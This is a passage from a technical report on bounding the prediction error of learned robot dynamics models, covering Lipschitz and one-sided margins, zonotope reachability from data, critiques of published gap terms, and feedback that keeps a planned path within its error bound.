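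Reducing L_g can be as effective as reducing ε. With ε back at 0.01, lowering L_g from 1.1 to 1.05 also gives 25 safe steps. If L_g is below 1, the safe horizon may be unlimited. With L_g = 0.9 and a clearance of only 0.05, the plan is safe for 6 steps when ε is 0.01 and indefinitely when ε is 0.005, because the margin then levels off at 0.05.

The gap beside the crate leaves 0.2 m of clearance on each side. At 1 m/s, where L_g is at most 1.1, an ε of 0.01 allows 11 steps, or 1.1 m of driving. Slowing to 0.5 m/s lowers L_g to 1.05 and allows 14 steps, but these cover only 0.7 m, so driving slowly extends the safe distance only if it also makes the model more accurate.

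### When the edge of the data comes first

These horizons hold only while the plan passes the domain check, which can fail long before the robot is near an obstacle. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states the formula with the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics and assumes that the trusted domain contains both trajectories.

Suppose the trusted domain consists of balls of radius r = 0.1 around the data points, and the plan stays within 0.03 of a data point. The domain check then requires m_k ≤ 0.07. With L_g = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, the check passes up to step 5, where the margin is 0.061, and fails at step 6, where it is 0.077. The guarantee therefore covers states only up to step 6, although a clearance of 0.5 would have allowed 18 steps. Even if the plan passed exactly through a data point at every step, the guarantee would cover only 8 steps.

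Doubling r to 0.2 extends the guarantee from 6 steps to 11 if ε and L_g hold over the larger domain. The gain is again logarithmic, for the same reason.

A model with L_g below 1 can also run out of trusted domain. With L_g = 0.9, the margin never exceeds 0.1, so a clearance of 0.5 is safe forever. But the check needs 0.03 plus the margin to stay below 0.1, and it fails at step 12. An unlimited guarantee requires

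r ≥ (distance from the plan to the data) + ε/(1 − L_g),

which is 0.13 in this example.

### The same growth in continuous time

Some learned models predict the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. Let the robot follow dx/dt = F(x, u) and the model dz/dt = G(z, u), with the same control u at each moment. Let ε_c be the largest difference between F and G, in metres per second, and L_c the Lipschitz constant of G with respect to the state, per second. If both start from the same state, the distance between them after time t is at most

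(ε_c/L_c)(e^{L_c t} − 1).

The proof uses Grönwall's inequality, which Thomas Grönwall published in 1919. Let D(t) be the distance between the two trajectories. Integrating both equations, and subtracting and adding G(x, u) as in the discrete case, gives

D(t) ≤ ε_c t + L_c ∫₀ᵗ D(s) ds.

Call the right-hand side R(t). Its rate of change is ε_c + L_c D(t), which is at most ε_c + L_c R(t) because D ≤ R. Therefore

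d/dt [e^{−L_c t} R(t)] = e^{−L_c t} (dR/dt − L_c R) ≤ ε_c e^{−L_c t}.

Since R(0) = 0, integrating from 0 to t gives

e^{−L_c t} R(t) ≤ (ε_c/L_c)(1 − e^{−L_c t}).

Multiplying by e^{L_c t} gives the bound on R, which also bounds D because D ≤ R. An initial uncertainty m_0 adds m_0 e^{L_c t} to the bound. When L_c = 0, the bound is m_0 + ε_c t.

*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (Janvier and Meunier, 2026) proves this for learned models and also gives a sharper form that uses the error along the true trajectory instead of its maximum. In that form, an error at time s contributes in proportion to e^{L_c(t − s)}, so early errors again count most.

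*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) applies the same inequality to the error in an estimated state between measurements. The error radius grows until the next sampling time and then returns to its starting value, a reset that an open-loop plan does not have. More frequent sampling therefore keeps the radius small.

### Why per-step figures need a time step

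A value of L_g means little without the length of the step it refers to. If h is the step length, the continuous bound matches the discrete one at every step when

L_g = e^{L_c h} and ε = (ε_c/L_c)(e^{L_c h} − 1).

The rows below all describe the same robot and the same model.

| Time step | L_g | ε | Steps in 5 s | Margin after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1.049 | 0.0049 | 100 | 11.6 |
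| 0.1 s | 1.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 11.6 |
| 0.2 s | 1.21 | 0.021 | 25 | 11.6 |
| 1 s | 2.59 | 0.159 | 5 | 11.6 |

A Lipschitz constant of 1.049 per 0.05-second step is equivalent to 2.59 per second, though it looks far better. If an engineer halves the time step from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds but keeps the old constant of 1.1 and per-step error bound of 0.01, the calculated margin after five seconds rises from 11.6 to 1,378.

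If a real model is refitted at a shorter time step, its error may not shrink this much. Suppose 0.002 of the ε of 0.01 comes from recording errors, which are the same size for any step length. At 0.05 s, ε is then 0.0059 instead of 0.0049, and the margin after five seconds rises to 14.1. The shorter step increases the margin here because the recording error is added twice as often.

When a model predicts rates of change, the margin also has to include the error from the numerical solver that turns those rates into a trajectory. *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (Song, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for an epidemic model, the solver's resolution affected the trajectory's accuracy even when training losses were similar.

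### Exact for some systems, loose for most

The formula cannot be improved using ε and L_g alone, because in some systems the prediction error equals the margin it gives. For example, suppose the state is a single number, the true dynamics are f(x) = Lx + ε, and the learned model is g(x) = Lx, with L > 0. The model is wrong by exactly ε everywhere. Starting from zero, the model predicts zero forever, while the true state moves to ε, then ε(1 + L), then ε(1 + L + L²), which are exactly the margins from the formula.

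This is a worst case in which every error acts in the same direction and every step widens the gap as much as L_g allows. *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* (2026) notes that the formula is an upper bound and does not show that real predictions diverge this fast.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each of 50 errors were +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the typical gap (one standard deviation) would be 0.07 with L_g = 1, compared with a margin of 0.50. With L_g = 1.1 it would be 2.6, compared with 11.6. Cancellation helps less in the second case because a few early errors dominate the total. Designers cannot rely on cancellation for a safety guarantee, since a learned model makes the same error every time it is given the same state and control. For example, a model that underestimates the robot's speed will do so along the whole length of a corridor.

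The other cause of looseness is damping, which pulls neighbouring trajectories together. The Lipschitz constant L_c measures how much the rates at two states differ relative to the distance between them, but not whether that difference narrows or widens the gap. For example, trajectories converge under dx/dt = −x and diverge under dx/dt = x, but in both systems two states a distance 1 apart have rates that differ by 1, so L_c = 1.

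### One-sided Lipschitz constants

A one-sided Lipschitz constant keeps the direction. It is a number c such that, for all states x and z and every control u,

(x − z) · (G(x, u) − G(z, u)) ≤ c ‖x − z‖².

The dot product on the left is positive when the rates drive the two states apart and negative when they bring them together, so c can be negative. The constant c never needs to be larger than L_c, because a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths.

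To get the margin, differentiate half the squared distance between the true and nominal trajectories. The model error contributes at most ε_c D and the model itself at most c D². Dividing by D gives

dD/dt ≤ ε_c + c D,

and so, for c ≠ 0,

D(t) ≤ m_0 e^{ct} + (ε_c/c)(e^{ct} − 1).

This is the earlier formula with c in place of L_c. The earlier proof would fail for negative c, because it replaced D with the larger quantity R, and multiplying by a negative number reverses that inequality. Working directly with dD/dt avoids the problem.

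For dx/dt = −x, c is −1. With ε_c = 0.01 and t = 5, the ordinary bound is 0.01 × (e⁵ − 1) ≈ 1.47, while the one-sided bound is 0.01 × (1 − e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0099. If the true system is dx/dt = −x + 0.01, the gap exactly equals the one-sided bound, so the ordinary bound is about 150 times too large.

For a smooth model, c can come from the Jacobian A, the matrix of slopes of G with respect to the state. The matrix measure of A is

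μ(A) = limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the greatest stretch a matrix applies to any vector. It is the rate at which a very short step stretches distances. For straight-line distance, *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) gives it as half the largest eigenvalue of A + Aᵀ. On a convex region, any upper limit on μ(A) serves as c. Another name for it is the logarithmic norm, and *Contraction analysis of switched systems* (2011) credits the idea to Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii, who introduced it independently in the late 1950s.

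Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, turn this into a method for computing reachable sets. They simulate one trajectory of a known system and surround it with a ball, whose radius they update by

δ_{i+1} = e^{c_i Δt} δ_i + K.

Here K bounds the solver's error in one step, and c_i bounds the matrix measure over every state the system could visit during that step. Enlarging the current ball by the greatest distance the system can travel in that time covers all of these states. If K is instead the learned model's error at the nominal state, the same recursion gives a margin, and c_i then bounds the matrix measure for the true dynamics.

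Because c_i is local, the balls can grow in one region and shrink in another. In a simulated electronic oscillator, the balls expanded where the matrix measure was positive without becoming too large elsewhere. In a protein-interaction model that always contracts, they shrank exponentially. The method handled systems with up to 200 states. Ajeyemi and colleagues also use a time-varying one-sided constant to compute the balls they add to their boxes.

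### What one-sided constants do for a vehicle

A vehicle on an open floor can't have a negative c. If it starts 10 cm to the left and repeats the same controls, its whole path shifts 10 cm to the left. The Jacobian therefore has a zero eigenvalue, and Maidens and Arcak note that the matrix measure is never below the real part of any eigenvalue. An open-loop margin for position therefore keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Feedback can pull the vehicle back towards the path.

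The one-sided constant is still useful for a vehicle. For the wheeled robot at speed v, L_c is v but c is only v/2. At 1 m/s with ε_c = 0.1 m/s, using c instead of L_c reduces the margin after five seconds from 14.7 to 2.2. The one-sided constant is smaller because heading errors cause position errors but not the reverse. *Simulation-based reachability analysis for nonlinear systems using componentwise contraction properties* (Arcak and Maidens, 2017) makes further use of such differences by analysing groups of coordinates separately.

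In discrete time, the constant L_g of the complete step already includes damping. The engineer loses it by splitting the step into the present state plus a change, g(z, u) = z + hG(z, u), and adding the two constants to get 1 + hL_c. Squaring the distance between two predictions and using both constants gives a better value:

L_g ≤ √(1 + 2hc + h²L_c²)

For G(z) = −z and h = 0.1, this growth factor is 0.9, the exact value, instead of 1.1. For the wheeled robot at 1 m/s, it is 1.054 instead of 1.1. With ε = 0.01 and a clearance of 0.5, the robot's safe horizon rises from 18 steps to 24. Halving ε would raise it only slightly more, and this improvement requires no new data.

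### Measuring and reducing growth in learned models

An engineer can also train a model to have a smaller L_g, but this may increase ε. Suppose the true dynamics are f(x) = 1.1x + 0.01 for x between −1 and 1. The model g(x) = 1.1x has L_g = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, and is safe for 18 steps with a clearance of 0.5. The model g(x) = x has a lower L_g of 1, but its ε is 0.11, so it is safe for only 4 steps with the same clearance.

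Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026), in *Small Models, Strong Priors*, describe this trade-off in models that simulate fluids and waves. Fine-tuning on predictions several steps long made their models less accurate over one step, which they attribute to trading a larger ε for a smaller L_g. They also note that training can't reduce the Lipschitz constant without limit. In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate at a long-run rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent, so an accurate model must have a constant of at least e^{λΔt} per step. Among the models compared, their larger model had an average rank of 1.94 for single steps but 3.00 for steps 21 to 60, and its long-horizon wins were on non-chaotic systems.

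Janvier and Meunier compared ways of training a model on short trajectories so that it stays accurate on trajectories five to eight times longer. Penalising the size of the model's Jacobian, which lowers L_c, helped on a chaotic equation but gave the worst results of the methods they compared on a rotating rigid body. Penalising the mismatch between the model's Jacobian and the true system's along the direction of motion worked on both. This makes the model error change more slowly along the path, so it targets part of L_e without forcing the model to be flat. The tests measured average errors and did not produce a bound.

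Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured how much learned models expand distances. They started a model from pairs of nearby or distant states, applied the same random actions to both, and calculated the ratio of their separation after 20 steps to their initial separation. They reported the 95th percentile of this ratio. For a simulated pendulum, adding a training penalty on multi-step disagreement lowered it from 2.51 to 1.74, which is equivalent to lowering a constant per-step factor from 1.047 to 1.028. If those per-step factors were valid values of L_g, the 50-step margin for ε = 0.01 would fall from 1.9 to 1.1.

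For a pole balanced on a cart, the stretch stayed near 3 at every penalty weight, although the 20-step prediction error fell. A model can thus become more accurate without becoming less sensitive to earlier errors. The 95% figure is estimated from sampled pairs, so it can't serve as a guarantee.

Another way to avoid the growth is to predict the state K steps ahead directly, without feeding predictions back into the model. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) shows that this gives a tighter bound than repeated one-step prediction whenever the direct prediction's error is below ε(1 + L + … + L^{K−1}). With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, this threshold is 0.456 for a prediction 18 steps ahead.

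However, bounding that error from data is much harder. The direct model takes all 18 controls as input, so the wheeled robot's five input dimensions become 39. A grid with only two points per axis would need about 550 billion log entries. The planner would also need a prediction for each intermediate step, because a bound on the final state does not show whether the robot hit the crate on the way.

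## Can sets with a shape give smaller margins than balls?

A double integrator is a simple model of a vehicle with momentum. Its state is a position and a velocity, and its control is an acceleration. Suppose the model is perfect and the only error is in the starting state, off by p in position and v in velocity. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, one step turns the error (p, v) into

(p + 0.1v, v).

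After 100 steps the error is (p + 10v, v), so its length has grown by a factor of at most 10.1. The ball recursion allows a factor of about 148, because the greatest stretch in a single step is L_g ≈ 1.05125 and 1.05125^100 ≈ 148. The one-sided constant gives about the same factor here, because it is ½ per second and e^(½ × 10) ≈ 148.

The difference arises because a ball bounds the size of an error but not its direction. The error that stretches most in one step has roughly equal parts of position and velocity. As it grows, it turns towards the position axis, where it hardly stretches. An error of (1, 1) becomes (11, 1) after 100 steps, and the next step lengthens it by less than 1%. The ball recursion applies the largest one-step stretch at every step, as if the error always pointed in the worst direction.

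Changing units removes much of the extra margin that balls add. If each metre counts as a fifth of a unit, the ball recursion bounds the position error from a 1 m/s velocity error at 13.6 m after 100 steps, close to the true 10 m. But the best scale depends on the length of the plan and is harder to find for systems with many coordinates. A set that changes shape as it moves avoids the need to find one.

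### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set with a centre c and a list of vectors g_1, …, g_q, called generators. It contains every point

c + β_1 g_1 + … + β_q g_q, with each β_i between −1 and 1.

A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre. In a plane, two generators at right angles give a rectangle, two at an oblique angle give a parallelogram, and three usually give a hexagon.

Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix A only requires multiplying the centre and each generator by A. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes is found by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. Both results are exact. A box in 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners but only 12 generators, so multiplying the generators by A takes much less work than multiplying the corners.

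For the double integrator, suppose the starting position is uncertain by 0.01 m and the starting velocity by 0.01 m/s. The generators are then (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). After 100 steps they are (0.01, 0) and (0.1, 0.01), which span a long, thin parallelogram. The furthest a zonotope extends from its center along one coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of its generators' entries there, so the position is uncertain by 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 m. The smallest ball around the starting box has a radius of 0.014, and after the same 100 steps the recursion gives a margin of 2.1 m.

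A plain box with one half-width per coordinate would also give 0.11 m here, but boxes do badly when the dynamics rotate. The five-dimensional linear test system of Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, has a pair of coordinates that follow

x_1 → 0.9323 x_1 − 0.1890 x_2, x_2 → 0.1890 x_1 + 0.9323 x_2.

Each step turns every error a little and shrinks it by 5%. The turned set no longer lines up with the axes, so enclosing it in a new square box at each step makes the box 12% wider each time. After 20 steps the box is nearly 10 times its original width, while a ball has shrunk to 0.37 times its original radius. Zonotopes follow the turning and shrinking exactly.

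The drawback of zonotopes is that every Minkowski sum adds generators. Analysts usually cap the number by replacing some of them with fewer generators that enclose the same region, which makes the set slightly larger.

### What the shape is worth beside the crate

The wheeled robot behaves much like the double integrator. When it drives straight at 1 m/s, a heading error of θ radians moves it sideways by about 0.1θ metres per step, so sideways position and heading follow the same rule as position and velocity.

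Suppose the one-step model error is at most 2 mm sideways and 0.002 radians in heading, and the start is known exactly. The zonotope's sideways reach after k steps is

0.002k + 0.0001k(k − 1),

where the last term comes from heading errors that build up and then push the robot sideways. The ball recursion uses ε = √(0.002² + 0.002²) ≈ 0.0028.

| Steps | Ball margin | Sideways reach of the zonotope |
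|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 m | 0.029 m |
| 20 | 0.095 m | 0.078 m |
| 50 | 0.62 m | 0.35 m |
| 100 | 8.1 m | 1.19 m |

The margin grows quadratically with the zonotope instead of exponentially, but this matters mainly for long plans. With 0.2 m of clearance, the ball allows 30 steps and the zonotope allows 36.

Using a zonotope helps the domain check even less if the trusted domain is a union of round balls. The whole zonotope then has to fit inside the union, so whether the check passes depends on the zonotope's length in its longest direction.

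### Computing the sets directly from data

Alanwar and colleagues compute zonotopes for an unknown nonlinear system without training a neural network. Their learned model g is a linear function fitted to the log. They assume that the true dynamics f are twice differentiable and Lipschitz, and that every disturbance lies in a known noise zonotope. In this report's terms, with L_f for the Lipschitz constant of f and b for the dispersion, the algorithm runs as follows:

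1. Start from the zonotope R_0 of possible starting states.
2. Build a gap zonotope for the places between data points. This is a box centred on zero with half-width L_f b / 2 in each coordinate, where each coordinate of f has its own L_f.
3. At step k, fit g(x, u) = a + A(x − x*) + B(u − u*) to all the logged transitions by least squares. The point (x*, u*) is the centre of the current sets of states and controls.
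4. In each coordinate, find the smallest and largest residual, which is the recorded next state minus the one that g predicts. These give a box.
5. Widen that box by the noise zonotope, because each recorded next state includes noise that may have hidden part of the model error. The result is the residual zonotope.
6. Apply g to the current zonotope of states and the zonotope of allowed controls. Add the noise zonotope, the residual zonotope and the gap zonotope to get R_{k+1}, then return to the third item.

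The theorem is that R_k contains every state the system can reach at step k. The controls can also range over a zonotope, so one run can cover many plans.

The construction resembles the earlier bound ε = L_e b + e_T. The residual zonotope replaces the largest training error e_T, and the gap zonotope replaces L_e b. Each coordinate has its own range, which need not be centred on zero, so the correction for a model that always underpredicts speed is in one direction only.

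Repeating the fit at every step, as in the third item, has no effect. A least-squares fit with a constant term gives the same function whichever point it is centered on, provided the data determine the fit uniquely. The slopes, residuals and residual zonotope are therefore the same at every step, and an engineer could compute them once.

In a small example, f(x) = x + 0.1x² on the interval from −1 to 1, with no control or noise, and the data are at −1, 0 and 1. The fit is g(x) = x + 0.067, and the residuals run from −0.067 to 0.033. The dispersion is 0.5 and L_f is 1.2, so the gap half-width is 1.2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.3. From states between 0.4 and 0.6, the true next states lie between 0.416 and 0.636, while the algorithm returns the interval from 0.1 to 1.0.

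### Does the gap term match its proof?

The proof shows that f at any point differs from f at the nearest data point by at most L_f b. The next state can differ by that much in either direction, so the gap zonotope needs a half-width of L_f b. The algorithm uses a half-width of L_f b / 2, which makes L_f b the full width.

This can make the theorem false. Suppose f is zero at data points 0.2 apart and rises with slope 1 to a peak of 0.1 halfway between them, with its corners rounded very slightly. Then L_f is 1 and b is 0.1. The fitted model is zero everywhere and all the residuals are zero, so the algorithm predicts a next state between −0.05 and 0.05. A system that starts at a peak moves to almost exactly 0.1, outside the predicted set.

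The factor is a step backward from an earlier version, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020), which used the full half-width L_f b.

Both versions also use the wrong constant. The proof shows that f(x, u) is close to the model's prediction *at the nearest data point*, but the algorithm uses the prediction at (x, u) itself. Both f and the prediction change between these two points, so the residual f − g has to stay small between data points. The correct half-width is therefore L_e b, where L_e is the Lipschitz constant of the residual.

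Even the full L_f b can therefore be too small. Suppose the data points are spaced 0.2 apart from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x at each, and f starts to fall with slope −1 just beyond 1. The model is g(x) = x, so it has no residuals at the data points. At 1.1 it predicts 1.1, but the true next state is about 0.9. The error is about 0.2, while L_f b is 0.1. The residual's slope there is −2, so L_e b is 0.2, which covers the error. An engineer who knows only L_f can use the earlier sum rule and add the greatest stretch of the fitted slopes to L_f.

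For a well-fitted model, L_e is usually much smaller than L_f, so the correction tends to shrink the sets. In the example with f(x) = x + 0.1x², the residual's slope never exceeds 0.2, so the correct half-width is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The predicted interval narrows from 0.1–1.0 to 0.3–0.8. The printed formula was safe in this example only because L_e was less than half of L_f.

For the robot beside the crate, the choice of constant matters more than the shape of the set. The robot's L_f is at least 1, so with a dispersion b of 0.1 m, a half-width of L_f b adds at least 0.1 m per step and uses up the clearance in two steps. A residual constant of 0.1 would add only 0.01 m per step.

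The later papers still use the Lipschitz constant of f. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) repeats the half-width L_f b / 2 in a safety layer for simulated robots. The online version from 2025 and the Koopman version from 2026, described below, also use this half-width, although their proofs state the bound L_f b.

### The region and its constants

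The constants L_f and b have to hold over every state and control that the system can reach during the plan, which is the region the algorithm is supposed to find. Alanwar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that any larger region will also work, but it requires more data or gives larger sets.

An engineer can resolve this circularity by guessing a region and finding constants for it. The same domain check as for balls then applies, so every computed zonotope, paired with its controls, has to stay inside the region. If one leaves, the engineer has to enlarge the region and start again.

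In *Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2022), Farjadnia, Alanwar and colleagues fix the region in advance. They assume known limits, such as physical ones, on every state coordinate and require the constants to hold for all states within those limits and all allowed controls. This removes the circularity, but the data must then cover the entire operating range instead of the neighbourhood of one plan.

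Selim and colleagues assume that the robot moves the same way wherever it is, so the data don't have to cover different positions. They still list the number of samples needed to approximate the Lipschitz constant as a limitation.

Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating both constants from data, using the largest slope between any two data points for L_f and the largest distance from any data point to its nearest neighbour for b. They call these good approximations if the data are evenly spread. Without noise, the slope estimate can be too low but not too high.

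The distance estimate can also be too small. On a regular grid with spacing h in n dimensions, each data point's nearest neighbour is h away, but the centre of a grid cell is h√n / 2 from the nearest one.

| Dimensions | Nearest-neighbour estimate | True dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | 0.5h |
| 4 | h | h |
| 5 | h | 1.12h |
| 12 | h | 1.73h |

If the engineer uses this estimate, the algorithm's factor of ½ is harmless in one dimension, because half the estimate equals the dispersion. But for the wheeled robot's five inputs, half the estimate is less than half the value needed.

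Real logged data rarely form a grid. A robot that records ten entries a second leaves a trail of closely spaced points, so the estimate of b is tiny even if the trail passes through only a small part of the region. The estimate is also tiny when the data form two dense clusters with a wide gap between them. A reliable value of b requires measuring distances from points throughout the region, not just from the data points.

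### What the experiments tested

Alanwar and colleagues tested three ways of computing the sets on a simulated chemical reactor with two state coordinates. The sets from the method for linear systems did not contain the sets computed from the true equations. Those from a method that assumes polynomial dynamics came closer. The Lipschitz algorithm gave the largest sets, which Alanwar and colleagues attribute to the algorithm's guarantee.

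In the 2020 reactor experiment, Alanwar and colleagues left out the gap zonotope, and the sets still contained the model-based ones. They write that guarantees require the term. In the small example above, the interval without the gap term is 0.4 to 0.7, which also contains all the true next states. Containment without the term shows that the residuals at the data were representative in that test, but it does not support the value of L_f or b.

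The 2021 paper also used recorded drives of a small autonomous car, with steering angle and speed as controls. The sets contained the car's true path, but each predicted only one step, so the experiment did not test how the sets grow over multiple steps. The noise zonotope had two coordinates, which implies that the state was only position. If so, the same position and command can lead to different next positions depending on the car's heading, and the assumed noise of 0.05 has to cover the difference.

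The paper gives run times for its linear and polynomial methods, though not for the Lipschitz one. All were measured on one laptop-class processor.

| Method | Linear system | Polynomial system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability with the true model | 0.007 s | 2.7 s |
| Basic data-driven method | 0.008 s | 0.03 s |
| Tighter sets, with constraints on the generators' coefficients | 12 s | 14 s |
| Tighter sets with extra knowledge of the system | 20 s | 17 s |

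The basic methods, unlike the tighter ones, are fast enough for a planner to run repeatedly. The Lipschitz algorithm uses the same fast operations as the basic methods plus a least-squares fit, so its running time should be closer to theirs.

The linear method also needs far less data. For a system with five states and one control, 30 logged transitions were enough, because a linear function can't change unexpectedly between data points. Noise leaves several linear models consistent with the log, so the method uses all of them, represented as a set of matrices. It needs no L_f or b, but its guarantee no longer holds if the system is nonlinear, as in the reactor example.

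### Updating the model during the drive

*Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) replaces the fixed log with measurements taken as the system runs. After each measurement, the method updates a set of possible linear models, giving less weight to older data. In the reactor test, a measurement's weight halves about every 17 steps. The method computes the residual zonotope from only the last five data points.

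The resulting model is local, unlike the single fit to the whole log. The sets were smaller than those of the 2021 algorithm for a simulated reactor over four steps and a small racing car over three. The paper shows the sizes only in plots and reports no run times.

The racing-car test included a 2 kg payload that the old log did not cover. With the payload on the car, the 2021 algorithm's sets no longer contained the true states, while the online sets did. This is an advantage over a fixed log, whose residuals describe the car without the payload.

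However, some of the reduction in size comes from using less data. For the same model, a residual range over five points is never wider than the range over a longer window. Naderi and colleagues report that a longer window makes the sets larger and lets them capture nonlinear behaviour over a longer horizon. In the reactor test, the window already contained the data for the steps being predicted, so the test does not show how the method performs on unseen motion.

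Five points also give only ten slopes from which to estimate L_f. Because the car has three state coordinates and two controls, these slopes give very little information about the steepest direction. The paper states that the guarantee does not hold while the data are sparse, and argues that it will hold once they become dense. A window that always holds five points never becomes dense, so the constants would have to come from a longer record.

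### Adding coordinates to make the system more linear

A linear model leaves large residuals when the dynamics curve. Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, reduce them by adding coordinates. Suppose x_1 becomes μx_1 at each step and x_2 becomes λ(x_2 − x_1²). The second rule is nonlinear in x_1. But if x_1² is stored as a third coordinate y, the rules become

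x_1 → μx_1, x_2 → λx_2 − λy, y → μ²y,

which are all linear. This is the idea behind the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system by how functions of its state evolve. Most systems would need infinitely many extra coordinates to become exactly linear, so a finite list leaves some error. For a racing car, the list includes the sine and cosine of the heading.

The algorithm moves a zonotope forward in the larger space and then keeps only the original coordinates. For each k, it compares the model's k-step predictions with the recorded trajectories and adds the range of those errors once, at step k. The 2021 algorithm instead adds a one-step error at every step and carries it forward, so its sets grow even where the recorded errors would have cancelled.

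Naderi and colleagues compared their new sets with those of the 2020 data-driven method and of CORA, a reachability toolbox that uses the true equations, on a simulated reactor and a second nonlinear system. On the racing car, they compared only with the 2020 method. The new sets were the smallest in all three tests, especially over longer horizons, but again the paper shows their sizes only in plots and gives no run times. In the reactor test, they estimated the exact reachable set from random simulations, which can miss extreme states.

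The method's weak point is its gap term, which adds the same L_f b / 2 at every k, using a constant and a dispersion for single steps. As with direct multi-step prediction, a k-step error depends on all k controls as well as the starting state. For the wheeled robot four steps ahead, the distance to the data therefore has to be measured in 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 dimensions. The theorem assumes that the residual and gap sets are valid bounds, so it does not show whether L_f b / 2 is large enough.

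## What does feedback change, and what did experiments show with and without it?

Better set shapes remove some of the excess from an open-loop margin, but they can't stop a real deviation from growing. A robot that measures its state and corrects its controls can. Its margin follows the recursion

m_{k+1} = ε + q m_k,

where q is the factor by which one step multiplies an existing deviation. Without feedback, q is L_g, which is at least 1 for a vehicle on an open floor. If feedback brings q below 1, the margin levels off at ε/(1 − q) or less.

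### Returning to the plan in one step

Knuth and colleagues use a feedback law that makes q zero. Suppose the robot is at x_k, close to the planned state z_k but not exactly there. It looks for a corrected control v_k that, according to the model, leads to the next planned state:

g(x_k, v_k) = z_{k+1}

Because their model has the form g_0(x) + g_1(x)u, this is a set of linear equations, which a computer solves quickly:

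g_1(x_k) v_k = z_{k+1} − g_0(x_k)

A cart on a rail has the model g(x, u) = x + 0.1u and a plan that moves it at 1 m/s from 0 to 0.1 m and then to 0.2 m. If the cart is at 0.103 m after the first step, solving 0.103 + 0.1v = 0.2 gives a speed of 0.97 m/s for the second step. At that speed, the second step cancels the 3 mm deviation and adds only its own model error.

The proof that the deviation never exceeds ε is by induction. Suppose x_k is within ε of z_k and the corrected control exists. Since z_{k+1} = g(x_k, v_k), the next deviation is

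x_{k+1} − z_{k+1} = f(x_k, v_k) − g(x_k, v_k).

The right-hand side is the model error at a single point, so its length is at most ε. If the robot knows its starting state exactly, every step ends within ε of the plan. L_g does not appear in the bound because the robot cancels each deviation before the next step can multiply it.

The law needs at least as many controls as state coordinates. The wheeled robot beside the crate has three coordinates but only two controls, and it can't undo a sideways deviation in one step because it can't drive sideways. A robot arm with a speed command for each joint can meet the requirement if the commands can move the state in every direction.

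The corrected control must also be within the motors' limits. If the cart is at 0.097 m instead of 0.103 m, it needs 1.03 m/s to catch up, which is impossible if its top speed is 1 m/s. The plan therefore has to keep some control in reserve. Knuth and colleagues bound the size of the correction before the run, when the planner knows only that the robot will be within ε of z_k:

‖v_k − u_k‖ ≤ P ε (L_0 + L_1 ‖u_k‖) / (1 − P ε L_1)

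Here L_0 and L_1 are Lipschitz constants of g_0 and g_1. P is the norm of the pseudo-inverse of g_1(z_k), which is large when the controls have only a weak effect in some direction. If P ε L_1 is 1 or more, the formula doesn't guarantee that a correction exists.

The LMTD-RRT planner grows a tree of possible paths by trying random controls. It adds a branch only if the branch passes the domain and obstacle checks with a margin of ε and the largest possible correction is within the control limits. It can also check that, from anywhere within ε of the path's final state, some control returns the model to that state. If so, the robot can stay near the goal indefinitely.

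The domain check leaves a gap in the proof. The error bound must hold at the corrected control v_k, but the check allows for a total shift of only ε from the planned state and control. For the simulated quadrotor, ε is 0.134 and each command acts for 0.1 seconds, so undoing a deviation of ε would require changing the commands by about 1.3, when the training commands ranged only from −1 to 1. The deviations in the experiments were much smaller, and correcting the largest would have required a change of about 0.1. The later domain check of Chou and colleagues closes the gap by allowing for feedback corrections.

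### Three early experiments

Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-dimensional system, a six-dimensional quadrotor and a seven-joint arm. They ran each plan with the feedback law and in open loop, and compared the method with a naive planner that skipped the domain and feedback checks. The table gives the largest deviation in each run, averaged over all runs, with the worst run in brackets.

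| System | Runs | ε | With feedback | Open loop | Naive plan with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.099 (0.199) | 12.84 (20.92) | 8.7 (15.2) |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | 0.003 (0.008) | 0.020 (0.040) | 10.6 (153) |
| Seven-joint arm | 25 | 0.111 | 0.010 (0.038) | 0.036 (0.142) | 0.09 (1.27) |

(The paper's text gives the quadrotor's worst deviation with feedback as 0.011 instead of 0.008. Either value is far below ε.)

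With feedback, every run of a checked plan stayed within ε. Without it, the quadrotor stayed close to its plan, but the two-dimensional system ended up far outside its trusted domain. This happened because the two-dimensional system's drift depends on its position, and in some places it increases a deviation along one axis by up to 18% per step, enough to double it in just over four steps. The quadrotor stays where it is unless a command moves it, so an earlier deviation mostly carries over unchanged. It also flew close to level, where small errors in its angles have little effect on its direction of travel.

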